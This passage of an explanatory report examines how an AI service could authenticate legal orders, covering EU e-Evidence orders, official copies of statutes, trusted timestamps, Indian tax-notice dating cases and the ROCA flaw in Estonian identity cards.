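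To receive the order this way, the provider needs a secure connection to the Irish system, which relies on X.509 certificates, the same format as in the earlier chain of three. The provider doesn't need a trust anchor for the Lisbon prosecutor. The systems must also prove where each message came from, using methods such as digital signatures and electronic seals.

Replying through the same system adds protection because the data goes to the authority registered there, so an impostor who emailed a forged order would receive nothing. But the system accepts evidence only up to 25 megabytes. A larger set of conversations would have to be sent another way, and the provider should then confirm the destination independently.

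### What the provider can check

Under the Regulation, the kind of data requested determines who must issue or validate an order, so a provider can check part of the order's legal basis.

| Order | Who must issue or validate it |
|---|---|
| Produce subscriber details, or data needed only to identify a user | A judge, court or public prosecutor |
| Produce other traffic data, such as who wrote to whom | A judge or court |
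| Produce content, such as messages or files | A judge or court |
| Preserve any of these data | A judge, court or public prosecutor |

The Lisbon prosecutor can therefore ask for the account owner's name but needs a judge's approval to obtain the conversations. If an order for conversations shows only the prosecutor's approval, an AI should question it even if every signature on it is valid. This is a rare case in which software could tell from the order itself that the issuer lacked the legal authority to make it.

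The emergency rules complicate the check. If someone's life is in imminent danger, an investigating authority such as the police may be able to order subscriber details without prior approval, but it must then seek validation within 48 hours. The provider has only 8 hours to respond, so it may disclose the data before anyone has validated the order. If validation fails, the authority must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. An AI that always required approval from a judge or prosecutor would wrongly reject some emergency orders. It should still reject an unvalidated order for content, which the exception doesn't cover.

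The order must also identify its addressee, the data category and the criminal law it relies on, and an emergency order must give reasons. An order sent to a customer-support address instead of the named office is suspicious, although the Regulation lets authorities send an order to another EU establishment if the named one misses an emergency deadline. The provider can do little to check whether the request is necessary and proportionate, since that depends on facts in the investigators' file.

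The Commission's technical rules also provide for a database of authorities that may issue these orders, including, where relevant, the geographical limits of their competence. This is close to the record of official powers that an AI company would need to use US PIV signatures safely. But the rules grant API access to competent authorities and two EU justice bodies, and don't mention providers. A provider has to trust that the system used the database properly, or ask an authority to check it. Because the database lists authorities, it may not show whether a particular person still works for one.

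### How far deployment has got

The EU e-Evidence Regulation took effect before the technology was ready. A week before the start date, ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* reported that the transmission system was unfinished and that most Member States had not adopted the national laws needed for the accompanying directive. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* added that many had yet to designate authorities or settle their procedures. Providers still have to comply despite these gaps. After the start date, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* warned that other countries could send orders even if the provider's own country was behind on implementation.

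The position was still unsettled in November, when Handsche (2026) warned network operators in *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours* that orders might start arriving before the rollout was finished. Later that month, prosecutors and judges met to discuss how they were adapting to the new rules (Eurojust, *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence*, 2026).

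During the rollout, a provider may receive genuine orders outside the system. The Regulation allows alternatives when an authority can't use the system, provided they are secure and let the recipient establish authenticity. A forger could exploit this by emailing a false order, claiming that the system is down, and setting an 8-hour deadline. Possible penalties, which ComplexDiscovery puts at up to 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, add to the pressure to comply.

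An AI service could test the forger's story in two ways. When a fault or maintenance affects providers' access, the Member State responsible must announce it on a website or tell the providers, so the service can look for a notice. An authority that sends an order outside the system must record the transmission in its national system, including the reference number, time, recipient and file name. The service can find the authority's contact details independently and ask whether that record exists.

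## How can a machine tell that it has the official text of a law?

A European Production Order must name the criminal law it relies on, and many other orders cite a statute or regulation. An AI that checks the citation needs the text that was in force on the relevant day, which is usually the day of issue for the law that authorises the order and the day of the alleged act for the law that defines the alleged offence.

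A language model can often recite a well-known statute from its training, but its training stops at a fixed date. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) warns that a model may miss later changes and confidently give a wrong answer. The AI has to look up the current text, and some sources are better than others.

### Official, authentic and convenient copies

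An official text is the version that a government has designated as authoritative. In American usage, an authentic text is one that a reader can show to be unaltered. EU law uses "authentic" in a stronger sense, for the edition that has legal effect. Unofficial copies, such as a statute on a free legal website, are usually accurate, but if one differs from the official text, a court will follow the official text.

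A text can be official without being authentic in the American sense. If a state designates its online code as official but gives readers no way to detect changes, an AI can read the code on that website and still be unable to prove that the text is unaltered.

### Signed PDFs from the US Government Publishing Office

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes federal laws and regulations on its website, govinfo. It signs the PDFs there in the name of the Superintendent of Documents, a GPO official, and adds a visible Seal of Authenticity. According to GPO, the signature shows that a document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". The signature on a statute is therefore the publisher's, not that of Congress or the president. GPO says it confirms the content before signing, but if it missed a printing error, the signature on the faulty text would still be valid.

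Software should validate the signature on a GPO PDF and ignore the visible seal, which is only a picture. GPO instructs users who want to add comments to a signed PDF to print it to a new PDF, which still shows the seal but no longer has the signature. Text copied from the file also lacks the signature, and many browsers open the PDF without checking the signature.

GPO's other formats are easier for software to read but lack this protection. When GPO introduced signed laws, for the Congress of 2007 and 2008, it published each law as plain text and as a PDF but authenticated only the PDF. Govinfo now also offers many documents in XML, a format whose labels let software go straight to a particular section. GPO's stated policy is to provide checksums for all its online content but signatures only for PDFs. A checksum is a hash, and anyone who alters an XML file can compute a new one to match,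 so it is useful only if the verifier gets the original checksum from GPO by a trustworthy route.

AI systems are likely to use the unsigned formats. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announced a test version of a server that lets language models search govinfo and retrieve its content. An AI that receives text this way relies on its connection to GPO's server as evidence that the text is official. That is reasonable at the moment of retrieval, but a saved copy carries no evidence of where it came from.

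If a lot depends on the citation, the AI can also download the signed PDF, validate it and compare the relevant section with the text it has. Page headers and words split across lines will cause some harmless differences, much like the false alarms in WarrInt, the prototype for checking court orders.

### The Official Journal of the European Union

The EU publishes its legislation in the Official Journal. The electronic edition has been the authentic one since 1 July 2013, according to the *Legal notice* of the Publications Office of the EU. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/216* cites a 2007 Court of Justice ruling that the EU cannot enforce an unpublished act against individuals. If an order relies on an EU regulation that the AI can't find in the Journal, the AI has a strong reason to question the order.

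The electronic edition of the Official Journal of the European Union originally carried an advanced signature. Under an amendment published in the Journal in 2018, it must now carry a qualified signature or a qualified seal, and EUR-Lex must publish the certificate so that the public can check the signature or seal. According to European Sources Online, the amendment allows a seal because the Publications Office can apply it automatically and publish faster.

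The signature is in a separate XML file, so a PDF of the Journal on its own contains nothing to check. The Publications Office of the EU's *CheckLex* is a free web page for checking the two files together:

1. The user downloads the PDF and its signature file, and uploads both to CheckLex.
2. CheckLex computes the PDF's hash and compares it with the one in the signature file.
3. It checks that an authorised signatory made the signature and that nobody has falsified the signature file.
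4. If everything matches, it shows when the Publications Office created the signature file.

An AI service could do the same with its own software. The certificate is qualified, so the service could use the EU trusted lists to find the trust anchor.

Even an official explanation of the law can be out of date. The *FAQ* of the EU Publications Office still describes the advanced signature of 2013 and cites a directive that the eIDAS Regulation has since repealed. An AI that relied on that page would accept a lower grade of signature than the law now requires.

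A few issues also have no authentic electronic edition. If its computer systems fail, the Publications Office can publish a paper edition that has legal force instead. An archived list, EUR-Lex's *Official Journal*, gives three such issues, dated 20 December 2013, 25 July 2014 and 14 October 2019. The 2013 issue contains that year's main regulations on EU farm subsidies. Software can download the electronic version of these issues, but EUR-Lex provides it for information only.

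### The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in US states

Many American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA), a model statute on publishing laws online that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2011. According to the Commission's *Current Acts*, the act requires official electronic legal material to come with a method for determining that it is unaltered. States must also preserve the material, on paper or electronically, and keep it permanently available to the public. Signed files are difficult to preserve because their certificates expire long before most laws go out of force.

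The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as having enacted UELMA. Montana (Montana Legislature, *HB 111*, 2025), Arkansas (BillTrack50, *AR HB1739*, 2025) and Oklahoma (Plural Policy, *HB 2258*, 2025) also enacted it in 2025, bringing the total to 25 states.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technology. A state could sign its PDFs as GPO does, publish hashes, or run a web page that compares a reader's file with the stored one. Montana's version requires publishers to consider methods compatible with those of other enacting states, but only "to the extent practicable".

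The cost estimates AALL collected suggest the states' plans differed widely. Twelve states expected no fiscal impact. Utah expected to pay $178,000 up front and $45,000 a year after that, while Ohio thought it might need an outside vendor such as LexisNexis or Westlaw, at more than $100,000 a year. An AI company can't assume that software built for one state's laws will work on another's.

State laws also differ in which texts they cover. Connecticut's law covers agency regulations and reported court decisions. California's covers the constitution, statutes and codes but not agency regulations, so it does not apply to a California regulation cited in an order.

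According to an article on Issuu, the Act presumes that an authenticated text is an accurate copy, and every other enacting state must apply the same presumption. But a state has to authenticate only the electronic material it has designated as official. The encyclopaedia article *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* reports that, as of 2025, only four of the enacting states (Ohio, Minnesota, Iowa and Hawaii) had designated their online codes as official, along with the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands. In most of the 25 states, then, an AI that reads the online code is reading an unofficial copy provided for convenience.

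### Official text that is not the law in force

Montana's definition of legal material covers laws "whether or not in effect". A state can therefore authenticate a repealed statute, and the check will pass because nobody has changed the words. Authentication doesn't show whether the law still applies.

The text of a law can also be published before the law takes effect. The governor signed Arkansas's version of UELMA on 17 April 2025, and it appears in the 2025 Arkansas Code. But in Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025), each section heading carries the note "Effective January 1, 2026." An order from November 2025 that relied on the Act would have cited a law that was not yet in force. Software that extracted only the body of a section could miss the note.

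Amendments also make the official text harder to check. The Official Journal published the eIDAS Regulation in 2014 and an amending regulation in 2024. The 2024 text consists largely of instructions to replace or insert particular words, so most readers use the consolidated version on EUR-Lex, in which editors have merged the two. That version isn't authentic, so to check an important article, an AI would have to validate both issues of the Journal and apply the amendments and any official corrections itself.

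The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject. Congress has enacted some of its titles as law in their own right, including title 18 on crime. Other titles, such as title 50, which contains the foreign intelligence surveillance law, are editorial compilations. Courts presume that these are correct, but if the wording differs from the acts that Congress passed, the acts prevail. GPO's signature on a page of title 50 therefore authenticates the compilation, and the verifier might need to consult the original acts to resolve a dispute over a single word.

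### The missing sections of the US Constitution

In August 2025, part of the US Constitution disappeared from the Constitution Annotated, a Library of Congress website that combines the text with essays on how courts have interpreted it. Kimberly Benoit, the Library's Inspector General, investigated and explains in *Management Advisory Memorandum* (2026) that an employee made a routine update on 4 August to reflect recent Supreme Court decisions. One link to an essay about Article I, Section 8, Clause 12 lacked a topic tag that the software required. The software detected the error and stopped processing Article I at that point, so the rest of Section 8 and all of Sections 9 and 10 disappeared from the page.

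A member of the public alerted the Library the next day, and technical staff uploaded a corrected file. Somebody accidentally overwrote it with the faulty version on the morning of 6 August, and it happened again just after noon. The Library fixed the page that afternoon. Benoit found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence.

The missing text included the protection of habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. Putterman (2025) pointed out in *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website* that the omission didn't change US law. But an AI that looked up the habeas corpus clause on the site then would not have found it, and might have concluded that an order citing it was false.

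Ordinary security checks would not have exposed the error, because the AI would have been connected to the Library's real server. A digital signature might not have helped either, because if the Library had signed the page automatically after each update, the signature on the shortened text would have been valid.

Two simple checks would have caught the error. Article I has ten sections, so software with a list of the expected sections would have detected that two were missing. The AI could also have consulted a second source. 404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished* reported that the National Archives' copy was still complete. The second source has to be independent, because many legal websites copy their text from the same government files and may copy the errors too.

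### Checking a citation

Suppose an AI company receives a court order under section 2703(d) of title 18 for the content of a customer's emails from two years ago. The AI can confirm that the section exists, compare any quoted words with GPO's signed PDF, and look for amendments Congress has made since the date of that edition. It can also check that the section provides for this kind of order.

All of these checks could succeed on a statute that a court has held partly unconstitutional. The text of section 2703 requires a warrant for the content of messages stored for 180 days or less, but lets the government use a 2703(d) order for older ones if it notifies the customer, and it can sometimes delay the notice. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails, whatever their age, and that the statute was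 unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain them without one. The ruling took effect without Congress changing the text, so the official words remained in the Code, and a digital signature on them is still valid.

The AI would have to search court decisions as well as statutes to find the ruling. A search can miss a recent or unpublished decision, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its own region. A lawyer should review whether the ruling covers this particular order, because that is a legal judgement. Having the right text of the statute also doesn't settle whether the investigators' evidence justified the order or whether the issuing court had the power to make it.

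A genuine order can fail the citation check because a clerk typed the wrong subsection, or because the AI has an old edition or an incomplete page. When a citation fails, the AI should try another official source, then ask the issuing court or agency which provision it meant. A citation that passes is only weak evidence that the order is real, because a forger can easily copy a correct citation from a genuine order.

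## How can a verifier know when an order was signed?

A verifier needs to know when an order was signed to tell which version of the law applies and whether the signer still held office. The signing time recorded in a signature is only the signer's claim, because the signer can change the computer's clock.

### Trusted timestamps

A timestamp is a signed statement by a third party that certain data existed at a certain time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual way to get one, known as RFC 3161. Suppose Judge Keller's court wants to timestamp her signature on a judgment:

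1. The court's software computes a hash of the signature. It sends the hash to a timestamping authority with the name of the hash function and, usually, a large random number.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length.
3. It puts the hash, the current time, a serial number and the random number into a reply, and signs the reply with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
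4. The court's software checks the authority's signature and confirms that the reply contains the same hash and random number. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

The authority never receives the judgment, so a court could timestamp a sealed warrant without revealing it.

Adams and colleagues call the timestamp a "proof-of-existence". It proves that the signature existed by the stated time, but the signature could be older, because anyone can timestamp a ten-year-old file today. The timestamp also doesn't identify who requested it.

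To show that an order was signed after a certain time, the judge can get a timestamp first and include it in the content to be signed. If that timestamp is from 10:00 and a second one, taken over the finished signature, is from 10:02, the judge signed between those two times.

Timestamps have a margin of error, which can matter near a deadline. If the stated time is 23:59:59 and the stated accuracy is two seconds, the authority may have created the timestamp just after midnight.

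In the EU, Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation gives a qualified timestamp a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data are intact. Anyone who disputes the time has to prove it wrong. A court may still consider an ordinary timestamp as evidence, but without that presumption. The presumption concerns the time in the timestamp, so it doesn't establish that the judge signed at that moment.

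### A key revoked between signing and checking

Suppose Laura Chen, the Park Service official who resigned at 5 p.m. on a Friday and kept her card, had signed a genuine order that Thursday. On Saturday she signs a false order and dates it Thursday. Her certificate's revocation takes effect at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, and an AI service checks both orders on Wednesday.

| Order | Timestamp | Result on Wednesday |
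|---|---|---|
| Genuine, signed Thursday | None | Indeterminate |
| Genuine, signed Thursday | Thursday | Passed |
| False, signed Saturday | None | Indeterminate |
| False, signed Saturday | Saturday | Passed |

Without timestamps, the validator can't tell the two orders apart. A timestamp from Thursday lets the genuine order pass. But the false order can also pass, because Saturday is before Tuesday and Chen can get a timestamp as easily as anyone else.

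If the AI service knew when Chen left, it could detect the false order by requiring a timestamp from before 5 p.m. on Friday, which the false order can't have. This stricter rule would also reject a genuine order signed on Thursday but not timestamped until Monday, so courts and agencies would need to timestamp their orders as they sign them.

### Linked timestamps

An RFC 3161 timestamp is only as trustworthy as the authority that signs it. A dishonest authority, or a thief with its private key, could put last year's date on a new document.

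Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a defence in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The authority links each timestamp to the one before it. In a simplified version, the link for request 102 is:

link 102 = hash(link 101, request 102)

Link 103 is computed from link 102, and so on. If the authority later inserted a false request between 101 and 102, link 102 and every link after it would change. Customers who hold the later timestamps would have the original values, so a comparison would expose the fraud.

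The authority can also publish a link from the chain in a place it can't alter. Surety, a company that grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work, printed hashes in the classified advertisements of The New York Times. To backdate a document to before a given edition, a forger would have to change the printed copies too. Bitcoin's designer later cited Haber and Stornetta's work and used a similar chain to put payments in order.

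Linking establishes the sequence in which the authority received the requests, but not how old a document was when someone submitted it. To check the sequence, a verifier needs access to the other links or the published values.

### Why a signature that passes in 2026 can fail in 2036

Judge Keller signed her judgment on 3 March 2026 with a certificate valid until 31 May. By 2036 her certificate provider may have closed. BankID's *Signature Validation*, a guide from a Norwegian signing service, warns that online status services may disappear and that authorities may stop publishing revocation lists. The algorithms used in her signature may also have become too weak to rely on. A validator could then be unable to confirm the signature, even though it was valid when she made it.

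The solution is to collect the evidence while it is still available and store it with the document. ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021) describes four classes of signature, called baseline levels in the EU's signature formats. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| B-B (basic) | The signature, with no independent proof of time |
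| B-T (with time) | A trusted timestamp over the signature |
| B-LT (long-term) | The certificates and revocation data needed to validate it |
| B-LTA (long-term with archiving) | A timestamp over all of this, which an archive can renew |

At the third level, a validator no longer needs the provider to be in business, because the file contains the provider's signed statement that the certificate was good. But the timestamp also depends on a certificate, which will expire too, so the fourth level adds new timestamps over the old ones.

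Suppose the certificate behind the first timestamp expires in 2031. In 2030 an archive adds a second timestamp that covers the judgment, the signature, the stored evidence and the first timestamp. It adds a third in 2035. A validator in 2036 works backwards:

- The 2035 timestamp is still valid, and it proves that the 2030 timestamp existed in 2035, before its certificate expired.
- The 2030 timestamp proves that the first timestamp existed in 2030, again before its certificate expired.
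- The first timestamp proves that Judge Keller's signature existed in March 2026, when her certificate was valid.

If the archive misses the 2030 renewal and adds a new timestamp in 2033, the new timestamp proves only that the first one existed two years after its certificate expired. By then, someone could have forged the first timestamp with an abandoned key. An AI company that keeps orders to justify its actions later therefore needs a schedule for renewing the timestamps.

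BankID's signing certificates last about 15 minutes, which is less time than a revocation takes to reach verifiers, so a verifier needn't check for revocation. It must, however, check the certificate's dates against the timestamp, because software that used the current time would reject nearly every BankID signature as expired.

### The Indian tax notices dated 31 March 2021

Some Indian case law concerns tax notices that reached taxpayers after the dates they carried. On 1 April 2021, a new law cut the usual time limit for reopening an old tax assessment from six years to three and required officials to send the taxpayer a preliminary notice first. Just before the change, tax officers generated a large number of notices under the old rules, all dated 31 March 2021. Many left the department's computers on or after 1 April.

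The old law required the department to have "issued" a notice before the deadline, so the courts had to decide whether that meant generating it, signing it or sending it.

In March 2022, the Allahabad High Court ruled in *Daujee Abhushan Bhandar Pvt. Ltd. vs Union Of India And 2 Others* on a notice that an officer had digitally signed on 31 March and the system had emailed on 6 April. The court held that signing a notice doesn't issue it, and cancelled the notice because it was issued too late.

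The Delhi High Court (2022) decided a much larger batch of cases that September. The department explained that an officer could generate a notice in its software and sign it up to 15 days later. If the officer forgot, the system would send the notice unsigned. The system sent emails in batches of 400 every two minutes, or 12,000 an hour, so that services such as Google and Yahoo would not blacklist it. On 31 March the average delay was about six hours, so a notice signed that evening might not leave until the next day.

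The department argued that this delay wasn't the officer's fault. The court replied that the department controlled the software and had known how it would behave. Under India's Information Technology Act, an electronic message counts as despatched when it enters a computer system outside the sender's control. These emails did so when they left the department's last server.

The court sorted the notices into five groups.

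| Group | Signature | How the notice reached the taxpayer | When the department issued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Digital, on or after 1 April | Email | When the email left the department's servers |
| B | None | Email | When the email left the department's servers |
| C | Digital, by 31 March | Email | When the email left the department's servers |
| D | Digital, by 31 March | Online tax account only | When the taxpayer first viewed it |
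| E | Handwritten | Post | When the department booked it for posting |

Each Group A notice also had a note at the bottom saying that, if the notice was digitally signed, the date of signature could be taken as its date. The department argued that the court should ignore the note because no law required it, but the court held the department to it. A notice dated 31 March, signed on 1 April and emailed on 15 April was therefore treated as dated 1 April and issued on 15 April.

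The court accepted the unsigned notices in group B as authentic because they gave the officer's name and office and came from the officer's designated email address, which was all the tax rules required.

### What followed the rulings

In May 2022, between the two rulings, India's Supreme Court decided in *Union of India v. Ashish Agarwal* that the department could treat notices it had wrongly issued under the old rules as preliminary notices under the new ones. The Delhi High Court applied that decision, so a taxpayer who proved that a notice was late could still face an investigation.

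Courts are still deciding such cases. The Chhattisgarh High Court (2026) relied on the Delhi ruling when it considered a notice issued, according to the department's log, at 12:19:37 on 1 April 2021, about half a day after the deadline.

Taxpayers sometimes argue for the earlier date. In a case on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, a taxpayer argued that the department had issued a notice on 31 March 2021. If it had, the time for completing the assessment would have run out. The tax officer disagreed, although the digital signature was timestamped 7:44 p.m. that day.

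### What a timestamp would have settled

A trusted timestamp on the signatures would have settled very little in Delhi. In group C, it would have confirmed that the officers signed by 31 March, but the taxpayers didn't dispute that, and the department still lost. In group A, a timestamp from April wouldn't have proved that an officer signed late, because a signature can be older than its timestamp.

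The taxpayers needed evidence of when the department sent each notice. The department's internal screen showed that one email left at 05:29:41 on 1 April and arrived four seconds later, but the taxpayers couldn't see that screen, and the "issued on" field for these notices was blank in their online accounts. An independent delivery service could have recorded the time for both sides. Under Article 43 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, the times of sending and receipt recorded by a qualified registered delivery service are presumed accurate.

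A timestamp would have been useful in a Calcutta case. A company challenged a tax demand from November 2022 on the ground that there was no assessment order behind it. While the case was pending, the company received an order dated 29 September 2021, which it said arrived on 19 May 2026. Chanda (2026), in *Universal Trade Venture Pvt Ltd vs Union Of India And Ors*, closed the case without deciding when the department had written the order, and left the company free to challenge it. A timestamp from September 2021 would have proved that the order existed before the demand.

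A gap between an order's date and its signature date isn't suspicious in itself. The Delhi High Court's order sorting the tax notices into groups is dated 24 March 2022, but the copy on Indian Kanoon (2022) has a signature dated 29 March. Prasad (2026), in *Pr. Commissioner Of Income Tax -10 vs Atul Kumar Bansal*, gave an oral judgment on 9 October, and the signature stamp on the written version is dated 21 October. An AI that rejected orders whose two dates differed would reject genuine orders like these.

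### India's document numbers

India's tax authorities also number their communications centrally. From 1 October 2019, income-tax officers had to put a computer-generated Document Identification Number in the body of each notice, order or letter, to stop them from issuing documents by hand with no record. According to SCC Online's *CBDT takes steps to ensure transparency in tax administration* (2019), a communication that broke the rules was treated as invalid and as never issued. The CBIC (2019), which handles customs and indirect taxes, applied a similar rule from 8 November 2019 to documents such as search authorisations, summonses and arrest memos.

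Centrally assigned numbers can roughly indicate a document's age. Among the examples in the Delhi High Court's judgment, the last part of the number is about 1,032 million for notices dated March 2021, 1,034 million for a letter of July and 1,037 million for a notice of November. If the system assigns numbers in order, a notice dated March with a number in the November range would be suspicious. But the tax department runs the system, so its numbers are weaker evidence than an independent timestamp when the department is accused of backdating. The department argued that a notice was issued once it had a number. The court disagreed, because the number was meant to create a record and assigning it did not send anything to the taxpayer.

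Some courts enforced the numbering rule strictly. SCC Online's *Non-Quoting of DIN India* reports that the Bombay High Court struck down a reassessment because the notice lacked a number, even though a separate letter supplied it. The Delhi High Court ruled against an assessment order without a number, but the Supreme Court temporarily suspended that ruling.

Parliament then relaxed the rule. According to JurisHour, a 2026 amendment prevents a mistake in quoting the number from invalidating an assessment on its own, as long as the order is linked to a number in some way. The amendment applies retrospectively from 1 October 2019, so software that correctly treated an assessment order as void in 2025 might now have to treat the same order as valid.

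The Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Referencing by Document Identification Number (DIN)* (2026) replaced the 2019 instructions on 31 March 2026. The number may now be in a separate document or the covering email, so a forwarded PDF may not contain it. Officers can also omit it in exceptional situations, such as a technical fault or an inquiry away from the office, but they must say so in the document and get approval within 15 days. In some of these situations, including those two, they must also upload the document with a number within 15 working days of issuing it. An AI that finds no number on an urgent tax order should ask the tax office, and may be able to check again about three weeks later.

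A forger or a careless official could also claim a technical fault. Thyagarajan's *Harishchandras and Yudhishthiras are extinct* (August 2026) describes a jeweller's challenge to a 2023 search in which officials seized gold. The search warrant had no number, and the officials blamed "technical glitches". The Madras High Court called this "a convenient fig leaf" because they had not recorded the actual problem at the time. It said an officer who can't generate a number should email a superior to report the failed attempt, and that without such an email the court would be reluctant to believe the explanation.

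## What happens when keys or algorithms turn out to be weak?

A timestamp shows when a signature existed, but not that the named signer made it. In 2017 Estonia learned that an attacker could work out the private keys on about two-thirds of its national identity cards from the matching public keys. A signature made with a key worked out this way would have passed all the usual checks.

### Estonia's identity card

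The Estonian identity card has a chip that holds the cardholder's private keys. Cardholders use it to log in to online services, sign documents with legal effect and vote in national elections (Parsovs, 2020, *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*). Government bodies also depend on it when they exchange documents.

According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), nearly 5,000 public and private services used the card. For most of them, in-person meetings and handwritten signatures were no longer an acceptable alternative.

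On 30 August 2017 Estonia received a warning about the identity cards it had issued since October 2014. Their chips, made by Infineon, had a flaw now known as ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack"). At least a billion chips worldwide had the same flaw, including some in identity documents in Austria, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia.

### How the ROCA flaw exposed private keys

An RSA key depends on two secret primes, which a chip should choose unpredictably. Infineon's software built its primes in a pattern. Matus Nemec and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, describe the pattern in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). Each prime p had this form:

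p = k × M + (65,537^a mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of the first several primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The chip chose only k and a at random.

In a simplified version, M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. The powers of 65,537 leave only 12 different remainders when divided by 210, while ordinary primes above 7 can leave any of 48. If the chip picks the primes 227 and 499, their remainders are 17 and 79, which are both among the 12.

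The public key contains the product of the two primes, 113,273. Dividing it by 210 leaves 83, which is also among the 12. The remainder for a flawed key is always one of the 12, because multiplying two powers of 65,537 gives another power of 65,537. Anyone can therefore test a public key for the flaw without knowing the primes. In the toy version, about a quarter of sound keys would fail the test by chance. For keys of the size used on Estonian cards, the real M is the product of 126 primes, which makes a false alarm practically impossible. The test takes a fraction of a second.

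The pattern also helps a forger find the primes. The smaller prime in the toy key must be below 337, the square root of 113,273 rounded up. Only 18 numbers in that range (not counting 1) leave a permitted remainder, so the forger can try them all.

A real key has far too many candidates for that, so Nemec and colleagues used a method, published by Don Coppersmith in 1996, that quickly finds the rest of a prime if an attacker already knows enough about it. The attacker guesses the prime's remainder and runs the method, which produces the prime if the guess is right. To reduce the number of guesses, the researchers replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. For a 2,048-bit key, the size on the Estonian cards, they needed at most about 21 billion guesses, each taking about a fifth of a second.

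Their estimates for breaking one such key vary with the assumptions.

| Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| About 141 years | One core of a server processor, in the worst case |
| Under 100 years | One core of a more recent processor, in the worst case |
| About $40,000 | Servers rented from Amazon, in the worst case |
| About $20,000 | The same servers, with the right guess coming halfway through on average |
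| Under $1,000 | Only the electricity, for an attacker who already owns the machines |

An attacker can divide the guesses among many processors, so a thousand cores would finish the 141 years of work in less than two months. At $20,000 a key, breaking all of the roughly 750,000 affected cards would have cost about $15 billion. But a forger of court orders needs only one judge's key, and many criminals could afford $20,000.

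### How Estonia responded

The researchers planned to publish their method on 30 October, which gave Estonia two months to prepare. The government didn't simply revoke the certificates because that would have disrupted health and tax services, financial transactions and work between government agencies (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020, *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*).

In September the government announced the problem and closed its online directory of public keys. This made keys harder to collect in bulk, but a signed document normally contains the signer's certificate, which includes the public key. Anyone who had received a signed order from an Estonian official therefore already had the key needed for an attack.

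Engineers meanwhile prepared an update that replaced the RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, which rely on different mathematics. The chips already contained the software for elliptic-curve keys. Cardholders could install the update at home with a card reader or at a police service point, so the country avoided replacing most of the cards.

At the start of November, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards that still had weak keys. Suspension, unlike revocation, is reversible, so cardholders could update their cards until the end of March 2018, when the remaining weak certificates became permanently invalid. Nobody is known to have used the flaw to forge a signature.

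The Estonian Information System Authority noted that academic researchers had provided the warning that the chip's suppliers and official international channels failed to give. Those channels were better suited to reporting past attacks than flaws that nobody had yet exploited. The Authority also concluded that services needed an electronic alternative to the card, and that a government can't by itself fix every fault in the technology it buys when that technology is used worldwide. The spare cryptographic software on the chips had prevented much greater disruption.

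### Keys that the manufacturer mishandled

Parsovs found other flaws by analysing the certificates in Estonia's public repository. The manufacturer had violated the security requirements by generating some private keys outside the chip. In several cases it had put copies of the same private key on different people's cards, so those cardholders could impersonate each other.

A separate manufacturing fault had corrupted the large number in some RSA public keys. That number should have only two prime factors, both enormous. A corrupted number may have many small factors, which are easier to find. In one case, the entire private key could be recovered.

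These faults undermine the argument that a signer must have used their own card and PIN. If two people's cards contain the same key, either person can sign as the other without stealing anything, because the forger only has to attach the other cardholder's certificate, which is public.

### What a verifier could have detected

Suppose that in October 2017 an AI service received an order with an Estonian judge's signature, forged by someone who had calculated her private key. A validator would have returned "total-passed" because her certificate was genuine, her provider was on the trusted list, the status service reported no revocation, and the document had not changed since the forger signed it.

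A list of approved algorithms wouldn't have helped either, because RSA was sound and 2,048 bits was an accepted key size. The fault was in how the chip chose the primes. The service would have needed the test for ROCA keys, which became publicly available only that month.

Verifiers can now run that test on every RSA key they receive. If they have a large enough collection of certificates, they can also check whether different people have the same public key. But there is no general test for a badly generated key. A verifier usually can't tell from one certificate whether the manufacturer made the key outside the chip or kept a copy.

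### Orders signed before the suspension

Judge Kask probably also signed genuine orders that autumn. Suppose she signed one on 15 September, and the order was timestamped the same day. Under Article 28 of the eIDAS Regulation, a suspended certificate loses its validity only for the period of suspension. Her certificate was valid when she signed, so the order can still carry a qualified signature.

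This rule prevents a bulk suspension from invalidating years of official documents. But it would also protect a forgery with a September timestamp. A cautious verifier might therefore want an earlier cut-off, and several dates are possible.

| Cut-off | Reason for choosing it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Estonia began issuing the weak cards | It casts doubt on three years of genuine signatures |
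| 30 August 2017 | Estonia received the warning | Someone else may have found the flaw earlier |
| 30 October 2017 | The researchers' publication date | It ignores anyone who worked out the method beforehand |
| Early November 2017 | Estonia suspended the certificates | It accepts signatures from the two months when officials knew of the flaw |

The government and the certificate provider decide when to suspend certificates, and a court decides whether a disputed order stands. An AI company can set an earlier cut-off for what it accepts as evidence, but it must still obey a genuine order. If it no longer trusts the signature on Judge Kask's September order, it should ask her court to confirm the order or sign it again with a new key.

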